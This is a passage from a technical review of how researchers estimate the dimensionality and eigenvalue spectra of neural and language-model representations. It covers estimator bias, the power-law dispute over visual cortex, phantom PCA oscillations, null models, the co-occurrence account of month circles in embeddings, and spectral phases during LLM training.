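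Chun and colleagues handle measurement noise by recording the responses to the same inputs twice and taking half the factors in each product from each recording. Noise that is independent between the recordings then cancels on average.

They first tested the estimator on simulated data with a true dimension of 50, and its estimates were close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. They then applied it to four brain datasets from mice, macaques and humans viewing natural images. The true dimension of these datasets is unknown, so they could only discard inputs or units and check whether the estimate changed. The corrected version was the most stable, but this is weaker evidence than matching a known dimension, and the correction can't make up for a poor choice of inputs.

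Chun and colleagues also applied the estimator to the language model Llama 3, using the last token of each of 483 sentences in nine languages. All 4,096 units in each layer were observed, so almost all the bias came from the limited number of sentences. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected measure was much too low but still rose towards the middle layers and fell afterwards. This is because, under the resistor formula, true dimensions of 50 and 100 would be measured as about 24 and 32 with 48 sentences. The order is preserved, but the second is only about a third larger, not twice as large. The uncorrected measure is therefore more reliable for comparing layers on the same inputs than for estimating the dimension of any one layer.

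The correction assumes independently sampled inputs. Tokens from the same prompt are not independent, so if a study counts each token as a row, its effective P is smaller than its number of rows.

### The dispute over power laws in visual cortex

The dimension of brain activity may not level off as researchers record more neurons, a question Wang et al. (2025) investigated in zebrafish. They also point out that two groups of neurons can have the same participation ratio but differently shaped spectra. A power-law exponent describes more of a spectrum's shape but is harder to estimate, and a disagreement over mouse visual cortex shows how much the estimate can depend on the method.

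Stringer and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, analysed the responses of about 10,000 neurons to some 2,800 natural images, each shown twice. They used cross-validated PCA (cvPCA) to estimate the spectrum of the signal, the part of the response that depends on the image. This method finds the principal components of the responses to one showing, projects both sets of responses onto them, and uses the covariance between the two sets of projections to estimate signal variance. *Disentangling signal and noise in neural responses through generative modeling* (2025) explains that the signal should covary between showings, whereas the noise, which differs from one showing to the next, should not.

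The variance of the n-th component was roughly proportional to 1/n, an exponent α of about 1. The pattern persisted when Stringer and colleagues used whitened images, which lack the usual power-law spectrum of natural scenes, so it did not simply come from the images' spectrum. In their theoretical explanation, a flat spectrum is efficient because the neurons use all their dimensions equally, but if the spectrum falls too slowly, the code is not smooth, and tiny changes in an image can produce very different responses. They argued that an exponent of 1 is the slowest fall compatible with smoothness, which would make the cortex as efficient as a smooth code can be. An estimate of 1.2 would not support this conclusion, which requires an exponent very close to 1.

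Pospisil and Pillow (2024) argued in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* that cvPCA is biased because noise influences which components it finds. For example, suppose the signal has variances of 4 and 1 along two axes, and the noise has variances of 1 and 4 along the same axes, with a covariance of 1. The total variance is then 5 along both axes, and PCA picks the two diagonals between them. The signal variance along each diagonal is 2.5, so cvPCA gives a flat signal spectrum of 2.5 and 2.5 instead of the true 4 and 1, however many images the researchers show.

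Pospisil and Pillow also simulated recordings that resembled the mouse data but had a known power-law spectrum. cvPCA underestimated the exponent, though by less when the signal and noise varied along the same directions. Their alternative, MEME ("minimize eigenmoment error"), estimates the average eigenvalue, the average squared eigenvalue and so on without first finding components, then searches for a spectrum with those averages. For example, if the eigenvalues are 4 and 1, the first two averages are 2.5 and 8.5, which are enough to recover both eigenvalues.

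MEME supported a broken power law for the original seven recordings, with an exponent of about 0.5 for the first ten components and about 1.2 for the rest. The cvPCA estimates of the exponent for the same recordings averaged 1.01. Compared with a power law with exponent 1, the broken power law implies lower dimensionality by one measure and higher dimensionality by another. In the preprint, 357 components accounted for 75% of the signal variance, compared with 902 under a power law with exponent 1. But the participation ratio was 1.68 times the value under that power law, or roughly 98 instead of 58 for 10,000 neurons, because variance falls more slowly across the first ten components. The peer-reviewed version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), describes the representation as substantially lower-dimensional than earlier work suggested.

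An exponent of 1.2 is still compatible with a smooth code, but it undermines the claim that the cortex is exactly at the limit. Pospisil and Pillow suggest that noise in the images and neurons might explain the spectrum without appeal to smoothness.

Their method also has weaknesses. Raising eigenvalues to a power gives the largest ones the most weight, so the averages of higher powers contain little information about the tail. The estimated slope of the tail therefore probably depends a good deal on the assumption that the spectrum has two straight pieces. Chun and colleagues also object that the method corrects for the sampling of images but not of neurons.

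Other groups still find power laws. *Spatial-scale invariant properties of visual cortex in mammals*, a conference abstract, used a different estimator and found one extending over more than 1,000 dimensions in both mice and humans. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2025) describes one across nearly four orders of magnitude. These results conflict with the reanalysis less than they seem to, since a spectrum that bends at the tenth component follows a single power law for most of its length, but the disagreement about the exponent is harder to reconcile.

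Cross-validation can also err in the other direction. In *A critical initialization for biological neural networks* (2026), Stringer's group found that, for ongoing activity, splitting the time points into training and test sets inflated the exponent, and they compared two halves of the neurons instead. Both the data and the split differ from those in the dispute about images, so the finding does not settle that dispute, but it also shows that the estimation procedure can change the exponent.

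### Waves and loops from smooth data

Researchers often plot activity along the first two or three principal components and look for a recognisable shape. Smooth curves are common in such plots, and a random process can produce them.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to a random walk, in which each position is the previous one plus an independent random step. They were interested in a network's parameters during training, where earlier researchers had noticed that the first two components hold most of the variance. The mathematics also applies to activations recorded at successive moments.

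In a space with many more dimensions than there are steps, independent steps are almost perpendicular to one another. The dot product of the positions at times s and t then depends only on the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of s and t. The details of the steps drop out. Once we centre the data, the eigenvectors of this table of dot products are cosine waves in time, and the k-th component's share of the variance is

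6 / (π²k²).

The first component therefore explains about 61% of the variance, the second 15%, the third 7% and the fourth 4%. Twelve components are enough to explain 95%. The squared shares sum to 0.4, so the participation ratio is 1/0.4 = 2.5, even if the walk moves freely through 10,000 dimensions.

At step t of n, position along component k follows cos(πkt/n). The first component traces half a wave and the second a full one. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. Other pairs of components give more complicated curves called Lissajous curves.

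Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared this prediction with the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters. They recorded the parameters at every step during three stretches of 1,500 steps and randomly projected them into 30,000 dimensions to make PCA feasible. The spectra resembled that of a random walk with a steady drift, which adds variance to the first component. The curves looked almost the same as those of a random walk. By the middle of training, a linear classifier instead had a flatter spectrum, typical of a random walk that a restoring force keeps near one point.

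An undirected random walk also produces two dominant components and a curved path, so finding them in ResNet-50's training is not evidence that learning takes place in a two-dimensional space. The training was clearly directed, since the network reached about 71% accuracy.

The effect is not limited to random walks. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss a paper by Shinn (2023), *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, which shows that PCA yields oscillating components from data that are merely smooth in time or space, or that contain the same brief signal at shifted times. In smooth data, neighbouring moments are similar, and the similarity often depends mainly on the gap between them. The eigenvectors of a matrix with that property are approximately sine and cosine waves, with the slowest waves holding the most variance.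 (The same argument can produce loops from word statistics, if the association between two months depends on their distance in the calendar.)

In a blog post, Konstantin (2012) built a vector of 250 entries from 50 random levels, each repeated five times, then made 1,000 copies of it, shifting each by a random amount. PCA on the copies gives sine and cosine waves, although the original vector contains no rhythm.

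Shifts arise naturally when neuroscientists pool cells that they recorded in different sessions. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016) explains the result with a Taylor expansion. If neuron i has the response aᵢz(t + τᵢ), where τᵢ is a small delay, then

aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t).

With no delays, the activity would lie along one direction. The delays add a second direction, whose time course is the slope of the signal. If the signal z is a single bump, its slope rises and then dips, which looks like one cycle of an oscillation. In that paper's recordings from a memory task, the second and third components related to the animal's decision closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one. The paper treats them as likely artefacts.

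Researchers who study stages in training have replied that the turning points of such curves can still be informative. They argue that when a process develops in stages, the first principal component tends to track how far development has progressed. The extremum of the second component then falls near the midpoint of development, which need not be the midpoint of training time. They report seeing this in a few systems, but the proof is incomplete.

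This reply is plausible, and it can be tested. In a plain random walk, the second component turns exactly halfway through the steps, so a turn at 20% of training would count against that explanation. It would not show that a new stage began there, because steps that shrink over time can also move the turn. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that random walks with shrinking steps resemble complete training runs. A better test would compare the real run with a random walk that has the same step sizes, and also look for an independent sign of change, such as a new ability that appears at the same point.

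### Choosing a null model

Each null model keeps some properties of the data and removes others. A result that differs from the null rules out only explanations that rely entirely on the properties the null keeps.

| Null model | What it keeps | False conclusion it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling each unit separately | Each unit's variance and the sample size | Units act together, when a small sample or a few high-variance units explain the low dimension |
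| Random-matrix threshold | The numbers of inputs and units | A large eigenvalue is a real direction, when noise alone can produce it |
| Simulated smooth data | The smoothness of the signal | A wave or loop reflects a rhythm or a stage |
| Untrained network | The architecture and the inputs | Training created the pattern |
| Surrogates with matched covariances | Correlations across units, times and conditions | Rotations or clusters are something beyond those correlations |

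Shuffling is the easiest test to run. In Horn's parallel analysis, the researcher keeps only the components whose eigenvalues exceed those of shuffled data. *Sleep reveals dynamics integrating and segregating movement and stimulus representations in V1* (2026) uses a variant on recordings from sleeping animals. The procedure finds the components in one part of the recording, scrambles the identities of the cells in the rest, and measures how much variance the scrambled data have along each component. Repeating this 10,000 times gives a range of variances for each component, and the variance of the real data should fall outside it.

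Shuffling each unit's activity over time also destroys its smoothness, so shuffled data are a poor null for data that drift. Shuffling a 1,000-step random walk in 10,000 dimensions would raise the participation ratio from 2.5 to more than 800. A researcher who saw this difference might infer coordinated activity among dimensions that are in fact independent. If the null were simulated random walks instead, its participation ratio would also be 2.5.

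Random-matrix theory replaces the shuffle with a formula. For independent noise of variance 1 and large P and Q, the biggest eigenvalue is close to

(1 + √(Q/P))².

When every true eigenvalue is 1, independent noise can produce sample covariance eigenvalues up to a threshold of about 4 for 1,000 units and 1,000 inputs, or about 17 for 1,000 units and 100 inputs. Anything below the threshold could be noise or a weak signal. With equal numbers of units and inputs, a real direction stands out only if its variance is more than twice that of the noise. An eigenvalue above the threshold is not necessarily interesting either, because related inputs, such as tokens from the same text, or a single token with a massive activation can push noise above it.

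The natural baseline for claims about learning is a network with the same architecture and random weights, tested on the same inputs. In simulations, *A critical initialization for biological neural networks* obtained power-law spectra from linear networks with random connections and random inputs, provided that the connections had a particular overall strength. A power law alone therefore does not show that a network has learned anything. Because the result depends on connection strength, the untrained baseline should use the actual network's initial weights, not an arbitrary random draw. The trained network may still use a pattern that was present before training, but this comparison can't detect whether it does.

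Surrogate data with matched covariances can test claims about structure that goes beyond correlations. Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) developed a method for generating surrogate neural data that keep the covariances across times, neurons and conditions but are otherwise random. These surrogates can be used to check claims about rotation. Dyer and Kording note that jPCA, a relative of PCA designed to detect rotating activity, can find rotations that do not exist. If jPCA finds equally strong rotations in the surrogates, the correlations are enough to explain the rotations in the real data.

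This test can reveal structure that the spectrum does not capture, such as separate clusters of features packed into a plane, where Gaussian surrogates would form a round cloud. It cannot support a claim about the spectrum itself, because the surrogates have the same spectrum.

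## How symmetry in the data fixes the spectrum

Smooth data can produce waves and loops in a principal component analysis without any network. Text is smooth in the sense that the names of neighbouring months tend to appear together, as do the names of neighbouring places. In many language models, the activations for the twelve months lie roughly on a circle in calendar order. This circle alone does not show that the models do calendar arithmetic by moving around it. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the same circle from counts of which words appear near each other, with no arithmetic involved.

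### From word counts to eigenvectors

A word embedding model gives each word one vector, whatever sentence the word appears in. The best-known such model, word2vec, learns only from co-occurrence, meaning how often two words appear within a few words of each other. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of i and j. For unrelated words, Pᵢⱼ equals PᵢPⱼ. The normalised co-occurrence matrix M* measures how far each pair departs from this:

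M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

Every entry of M* lies between −2 and 2, and pairs that co-occur at the chance rate have the value 0. A pair that co-occurs three times as often as chance has the value (3 − 1)/2 = 1, which is close to the natural logarithm of 3, 1.10. In general, M* approximates the logarithm of Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ).

The theory relies on an earlier result by Karkada and others. Training word2vec is approximately the same as choosing word vectors whose dot products match M* as closely as possible. If the vectors have d dimensions, the best match uses the d eigenvectors of M* with the largest eigenvalues. The coordinate of word i along component m is

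√λₘ × φₘ(i),

where λₘ is the eigenvalue and φₘ(i) is the eigenvector's entry for word i. *The Spectral Underpinning of word2vec* (2020) had already found a similar connection. It showed that when the vectors are small, word2vec behaves like a method that looks for leading eigenvectors, and its numerical examples gave very similar results for the two.

The counts therefore determine the word vectors up to a rotation, which does not affect the spectrum. To find the spectrum for the months alone, we take their 12 × 12 block of M* and centre it. If the embedding has enough dimensions, the centred block equals XXᵀ, the dot products between the centred month vectors, which are the rows of X. XXᵀ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as XᵀX, so dividing them by 12 gives the nonzero eigenvalues of the covariance matrix.

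### Why a ring of words becomes a circle

Karkada and colleagues assume translation symmetry, which means that the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the interval between them. January and February then have the same value as November and December. Each row of the block is the row above it shifted by one place, with the last entry moving to the front. Such a matrix is circulant, and its eigenvectors are always waves.

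To see why, let c(d) be the value at distance d around a ring of n words, and multiply the matrix by a wave with k cycles. Row a of the result is

Σ_b c(b − a) e^(2πikb/n) = [Σ_d c(d) e^(2πikd/n)] × e^(2πika/n),

where i is the square root of −1 and we have substituted d = b − a. The bracket does not depend on a, so the output is the original wave multiplied by a constant, which makes the wave an eigenvector. Since c(d) = c(−d), its eigenvalue is

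λₖ = Σ_d c(d) cos(2πkd/n).

Waves with k and n − k cycles have the same eigenvalue, and we can combine them into a sine and a cosine. The principal components therefore mostly come in pairs with equal variance, and plotting the two members of a pair against each other gives a circle. The wave with k = 0 is constant, and centring removes it.

The four seasons form a ring small enough to work out its spectrum by hand. Suppose the co-occurrence value is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones.

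| Pattern over winter, spring, summer, autumn | Eigenvalue | Share of variance after centring |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.2 | removed |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 44% |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 44% |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2 | 11% |

The two patterns with eigenvalue 0.8 place the seasons on a circle, which holds 1.6/1.8, or 89%, of the variance. The participation ratio is 2.45. The last pattern raises winter and summer and lowers spring and autumn, so in three dimensions the ring bends into a saddle. The months also form a ring bent into a saddle, and the bend comes from the wave with two cycles a year. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) had noted that the circles of days and months in language models look considerably distorted in three dimensions. On this theory, the second wave should account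 for much of that distortion.

Symmetry determines the eigenvectors, but the eigenvalues depend on how co-occurrence changes with distance. If opposite seasons had the value 0.5 and neighbouring ones 0.2, the eigenvectors would be the same, but the alternating pattern would have the largest eigenvalue, 1.1, and the circle would account for only 48% of the variance. A circle dominates for the months because their co-occurrence falls smoothly as the interval between them grows.

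The spectrum also depends on the diagonal of the matrix, which records how often a word appears near itself. Raising it from 1 to 1.5 in the example adds 0.5 to every eigenvalue. The patterns and their order stay the same, but the circle's share falls to 79% and the participation ratio rises to 2.81. On real data, the smooth curve that Karkada and colleagues fit to the month counts fails on the diagonal. They point out that this doesn't affect the order of the eigenvectors. But it does affect any dimension count, so the theory predicts the shape of the months' representation better than its dimension.

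Elsewhere, co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the interval, and this gives a formula for the spectrum. Let σ be the interval over which the association falls by a factor of e, measured in half-years. For many evenly spaced dates, the two components with n cycles a year each have an eigenvalue proportional to

1 / (1 + π²σ²n²).

With σ = 1, or six months, the first pair holds about 59% of the variance and the second about 16%.

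### Years, maps and linear probes

Historical years form a line with two ends, so their matrix is not circulant. For exponential decay, Karkada and colleagues still found the exact eigenvectors, which are again sines and cosines (shifted to average zero). Conditions at the two ends set their frequencies, and the number of cycles is generally not a whole number. If σ is half the length of the period, the first component has about 0.65 of a cycle and explains 45% of the variance, and the second has about 1.05 cycles and explains 20% of the variance.

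These two components form an open arch when plotted against each other, and other pairs form Lissajous curves. The slowest waves have the most variance, so the years look like a smooth arch in two dimensions but show ripples when more components are included.

A random walk produces a similar arch, and the predicted shares of variance approach those of the walk as σ grows, so the arch is not distinctive. The evidence for the text-based explanation is that researchers can measure σ from word counts and then predict the curve.

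The same reasoning applies to maps, although places are unevenly spaced and the eigenvectors must be calculated numerically. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues assumed that co-occurrence falls exponentially with distance and chose the decay rate by eye. The leading components varied slowly across the country and resembled those found in word embeddings, a text embedding model and the language model Gemma 2 2B.

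This also explains why a linear probe can read dates and coordinates from activations. A weighted sum of slow waves can approximate a straight line, and the year is a straight-line function of position in the sequence. With r components, the best probe computes the Fourier series of that line, cut off after the waves that those components contain. For a large grid that wraps around, the squared error as a fraction of the variance is at most about

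12 / (π²(r − 1))

in one dimension, and it falls in proportion to 1/√r in two. Thirteen components are therefore enough to bring the error down to about 10% for a date, while the corresponding bound for a map requires about 145.

Karkada and colleagues tested this with word embeddings for the years 1900 to 2020, training each probe on 60 randomly chosen years. The training error fell at about the predicted rate. The error on the other years rose sharply as the number of components approached 60, enough for the probe to fit its training years exactly. Standard regularisation removed this peak.

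Researchers have often taken successful decoding of places and dates as evidence that language models contain a model of the world. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how much of this information can be decoded from fixed word vectors. He took 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures from a study by Gurnee and Tegmark and represented each name by the average of its words' vectors. Linear probes on these averages explained 50–59% of the variance in coordinates and 42–57% in year of death. Probes on the activations of Llama-2-7B explained about 87% and 78%.

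Averaging the words in a name can't distinguish two towns called Springfield, so Barenholtz also tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles. These explained 79% of the variance in coordinates and 80% in year of death, compared with 89–90% and 82% for Llama-2 on the same items. The article vectors have an advantage because each is already matched to the correct place or person, while with Llama-2 the identity must be inferred from the name.

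Most of Llama-2's advantage over averaged word vectors came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within countries, even Llama-2 ordered places poorly, with a correlation of 0.35 for latitude. When Barenholtz trained probes on four continents and tested them on a fifth, every representation did worse than guessing the average of the held-out places. We should expect roughly this if decoding depends on fitting a sum of waves, because a fit that is good between the training points can be useless beyond them.

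### How well the predictions fit

The main test used 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia. Karkada and colleagues measured how the co-occurrence of months and years falls with distance, fitted σ to those measurements and calculated the curves. Because σ comes from the counts, they did not have to adjust the curves to fit the embeddings. The predictions closely matched the month circle, the curve of years and, when each calendar date counted as one word, the Lissajous curves of the 365 dates. However, the word "May" sits away from its place on the circle because it is also a verb, so they excluded it when computing the components. The curve of years also has kinks at the two world wars, which many articles discuss.

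The test is less conclusive than the close match suggests, for two reasons. The embeddings came from diagonalising M*, not from running word2vec, so the comparison tests the assumptions about symmetry and decay but not the claim about training. The theory also treats M* as having no negative eigenvalues, but about half of the Wikipedia matrix's eigenvalues are negative. Dot products between vectors cannot reproduce negative eigenvalues, and the embeddings effectively drop the minus signs. As a result, the predictions usually get the absolute size of the components wrong, although their frequencies and relative sizes appear to be right.

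Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured the fit for months on a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million tokens. The average co-occurrence value for each interval between months explained 87% of the variation among pairs. The month vectors, which also came from diagonalising the matrix, had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the predicted circles after alignment, compared with 0.35 when the months were shuffled. The median angle between neighbouring months was 31 degrees on the first circle and 66 on the second, where the theory predicts 30 and 60.

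The theorems do not cover language models, whose activations depend on the whole prompt. Even so, Gemma 2 2B's activations formed a similar circle for months and a similar curve for years. The comparisons are mostly visual, and the activations also reflect how the model splits text into tokens. Gemma processes numbers digit by digit, so years with the same last digits have similar activations. For US states, the leading component of the activations separated names by their number of tokens, and Karkada and colleagues left that component out.

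Storan and colleagues also extended the theory to other symmetries. A mathematical group is a set of reversible changes that can be combined, such as shifting the calendar by any number of months. Its irreducible representations are ways of writing those changes as matrices that cannot be split into smaller blocks. If the changes leave the co-occurrence statistics unaffected, these representations determine the eigenvectors. For shifts around a ring, the representations are the Fourier frequencies.

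In Bach's chorales, for instance, the co-occurrence of the 24 major and minor chords barely changes when every chord is transposed or inverted. Imposing that symmetry on the counts kept 82% of their variation, more than under any of 2,000 random relabelings of the chords. The theory then predicts two interleaved circles, one for major chords and one for minor, arranged in the order of the circle of fifths. The chord embeddings matched this prediction with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. For ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, the similarity was 0.91. However, the ChordBERT prediction used dot products between the model's activations instead of counts from the music, so the comparison tests whether the activations are symmetric but does not show why.

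For points on a sphere, the theory predicts blocks of 3, 5 and 7 components with equal variance. Storan and colleagues compared this prediction with activations from Mistral Large 2 for 188 stars and constellations. The patterns appeared in the predicted order, but the first two blocks had four components each. The extra component in the first block mostly distinguished stars from constellations. The angle between two objects explained only about half of the variation in their similarity, so the symmetry is much less exact here than for months or chords.

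Related theories replace the ring with other structures. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) considers words with yes-or-no attributes, such as gender and royalty. When each attribute affects co-occurrence independently, each leading eigenvector corresponds to one attribute. This explains why subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses distance on a tree of categories instead of distance on a calendar.

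### Deleting the months' co-occurrences

If the circle came directly from counts of month pairs, removing those counts should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues describe the test as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but in the experiment they edited the matrix. They set Pᵢⱼ to PᵢPⱼ for every pair of months, which made the months' block of M* zero, and left the other entries alone. (Deleting whole sentences would also have changed the counts between months and other words.)

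With 1,000-dimensional vectors for 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the correct order. The dot products between the month vectors were close to the deleted co-occurrence values.

This happens because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" shows the opposite pattern. Karkada and colleagues also tested a matrix containing only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the month pairs set to zero, and still obtained a circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in the wrong order.

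Their model treats the time of year t as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that affects many words at once. Each word i has a preferred time tᵢ, and its frequency at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) × [1 + g(t − tᵢ)],

where g is a bump that averages zero over the year and is the same for all words. If words occur independently once the time of year is given, averaging over the year yields

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j) × [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)],

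where K is the average product of the two words' bumps. Co-occurrence now depends only on the difference between preferred times, so the symmetry follows from the model and no longer has to be assumed. It covers all the seasonal words, of which the months are only a few. The largest eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the deleted block of 144 entries stays the same size. With enough seasonal words, the deletion hardly affects the leading eigenvectors.

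We can check this with the four seasons. Suppose each season has 25 additional words tied to it, and the matrix entry for any two words is 1 if they share a season, 0.5 if their seasons are adjacent, and 0.2 if their seasons are opposite. If we then set all 16 entries among the four season names to zero, an embedding that keeps the four largest eigenvectors still places the names on the same bent ring, with 93% of their original variance. With one additional word per season instead of 25, the names would keep only 45% of it.

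An embedding with far fewer dimensions than words keeps only the strongest patterns in M*, and those come from the seasonal vocabulary as a whole. It therefore doesn't have to reproduce the zeros, as an embedding that matched every entry would. The vocabulary also has patterns unrelated to time, such as gender and number. Karkada and colleagues show that in an idealised model these occupy separate eigenvectors and leave the circle intact.

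The deletion test makes it unlikely that the circle in word embeddings depends on direct comparisons between months. The evidence is weaker for language models because the experiment did not retrain one. If the explanation also holds for language models, filtering a few sentences out of their training data would probably not remove the circle.

### The origin of a geometry and its use

The theory explains the month circle better than a description of activations could. It explains where the circle comes from, and it predicts the further waves that bend it and which changes to the data should or should not destroy it. But it explains only how the representation arises, and an account of the mechanism would also have to explain what the later layers do with it.

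A word embedding model has a month circle even though it performs no calendar arithmetic. If learning ordinary word statistics is enough to produce the circle, we should expect to find it both in language models that calculate by moving around it and in those that never do. Its presence is therefore very weak evidence of which kind of model we have. The same is true of the paired eigenvalues, the arch of years and the success of a linear probe. A geometry that word statistics don't predict would be stronger evidence. For example, small networks trained only on modular addition can't get their Fourier patterns from the statistics of natural text.

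A model could still use a circle that originates in word counts. Training could produce the geometry first and then build calculations on it. The evidence on whether models use the circle is mixed. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B has a month circle but works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and converting that to February. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), however, reports that distances between months and between weekdays in the same model's activations approximately match distances between its output probabilities.

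Karkada and colleagues write that representations matter because a model exploits their geometry while processing an input. Their examples are addition, analogies and decisions about line breaks, and they cite Feucht and colleagues for addition. That study found that the model adds with Fourier features, but these had periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than the 12-month period that the co-occurrence theory explains. The best evidence of use therefore concerns different circles from the one the theory accounts for.

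They also suggest dividing interpretability into two research programmes, one on how representations arise from training and another on how a model combines them to produce its behaviour. They place their paper in the first.

Word counts can still serve the second programme as a null model. Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activations everything a linear map could predict from fixed word vectors. This removed at most a third of the variance in the activations, but it cut the share of variance in coordinates that a probe could explain from 88% to between 27% and 39%. Removing the same amount of variance along random directions had almost no effect. The remaining information is a better place to look for the model's own processing, though some of it may reflect word associations that fixed vectors are too crude to capture.

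The month circle clearly departs from the word counts in one way. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma only the names of the months, "May" was out of place in every layer. When the words "The month of the year is" came before the month, the distortion faded from one layer to the next. A fixed word vector cannot change with its context, so this correction must come from computation inside the network.

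## Spectra of trained language models across layers and training

The month circle is a pattern among a few words, usually at one layer of a fully trained model. Other researchers have computed spectra on ordinary text, at every layer and at many points during training. Several groups interpret the resulting patterns as stages of learning or processing.

### Phases of pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked the spectrum during pretraining in two open model families, OLMo-2 (1 and 7 billion parameters) and Pythia (160 million to 12 billion). At each checkpoint they ran 15,000 passages of web text through the model and kept one vector per passage, the last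 layer's output for the last token. From the covariance of these vectors they computed the effective rank, which they call RankMe, and the power-law exponent α.

The prediction error fell almost steadily, but the effective rank collapsed while the learning rate was increasing, then rose two- to threefold, then fell again as variance concentrated along the leading directions. The exponent moved in the opposite direction. Intermediate layers went through the same sequence, and OLMo-2 7B showed signs of another rise and fall late in training. Li and colleagues call the phases "warmup", "entropy-seeking" and "compression-seeking". The last two names describe only whether the effective rank rises or falls, although they suggest a purpose.

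To connect the phases to behaviour, Li and colleagues compared five Pythia models with an n-gram model, which predicts the next token from counts of what followed the same preceding tokens in the training text. Their n-gram model used the longest preceding string that occurs in that text, which was five tokens or fewer in 89% of cases on questions from TriviaQA, a factual quiz. The rank correlation between the Pythia and n-gram probabilities rose while the effective rank was expanding, peaked near the end of the expansion, and then levelled off or dipped. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved in both phases, while accuracy on TriviaQA improved mostly during the contraction. Li and colleagues conclude that models memorise short-range statistics during the expansion and learn longer-range dependencies during the contraction.

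This is evidence about timing, and they describe their findings as "primarily correlational". Any model that ends up better than word counts will probably match the counts first and depart from them later, regardless of how its spectrum changes. The five Pythia models also saw the same data in the same order, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent training runs would be.

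The most informative part of the study is a much simpler network that goes through the same phases. A linear layer produces a few features, and a second linear layer uses them to score a larger number of classes. The effective rank rises and then falls if some classes are more common than others, but it rises and levels off if the classes are equally common or there are as many features as classes. The common classes separate first, and the rare ones separate later and have to share directions that are already in use. Language models meet both conditions for the fall, since word frequencies are very uneven and the vocabulary is much larger than the number of units.

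A theorem in the paper is meant to explain the contraction by showing that each singular value grows at a rate proportional to its size. This isn't quite enough, because if two singular values grow by the same proportion, the gap between them widens but their ratio stays the same. For example, if 2 and 1 both grow by half, they become 3 and 1.5, and the effective rank doesn't change. The leading singular value must also grow by a larger proportion than the others, which the theorem allows but does not guarantee. It does so in the simulation.

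The simple network's effective rank also contracts, even though the network has no long-range dependencies to learn. I think a contraction in a language model is therefore not a sign that the model is learning such dependencies, although both may happen at the same time.

### Removing the leading directions

Li and colleagues also measured accuracy on SciQ after removing the 10 or 50 principal components with the most variance from the representation, or after keeping only those components. Guessing would give 25%, since each question has four options.

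| Model | Unchanged | Top 10 removed | Only top 10 kept | Top 50 removed | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 22.5% | 83.5% | 31.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 20.2% | 90.6% | 32.7% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 95.3% | 94.3% | 19.9% | 95.4% | 32.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 15.5% | 97.0% | 30.8% |

The directions with the most variance are neither necessary nor sufficient for answering these questions, as in the earlier example with variances of 100 and 1. This is compatible with the pruning results of Thrash and colleagues, who removed at most 30% of the directions, whereas keeping 50 of Pythia-1B's 2,048 directions removes almost 98%.

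Li and colleagues' test supports the claim that most of what SciQ requires lies outside the top 50 directions, but not their broader conclusion that effective language understanding needs the entire spectrum. What SciQ requires from the remaining directions might be spread over all of them or confined to a few hundred, and cutoffs at 10 and 50 cannot distinguish these cases.

The result also fits poorly with the account of the contraction. The effective rank falls because variance concentrates in the leading directions, and Li and colleagues link this concentration to better performance. But the trained models can answer SciQ questions without those directions.

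### Post-training

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to make it follow instructions and solve problems. Li and colleagues measured effective rank across three such stages in the Tülu 3.1 version of Llama 3.1 8B. The effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and again during direct preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. It then fell during reinforcement learning with rewards based on checks a program can make, such as whether a maths answer is correct.

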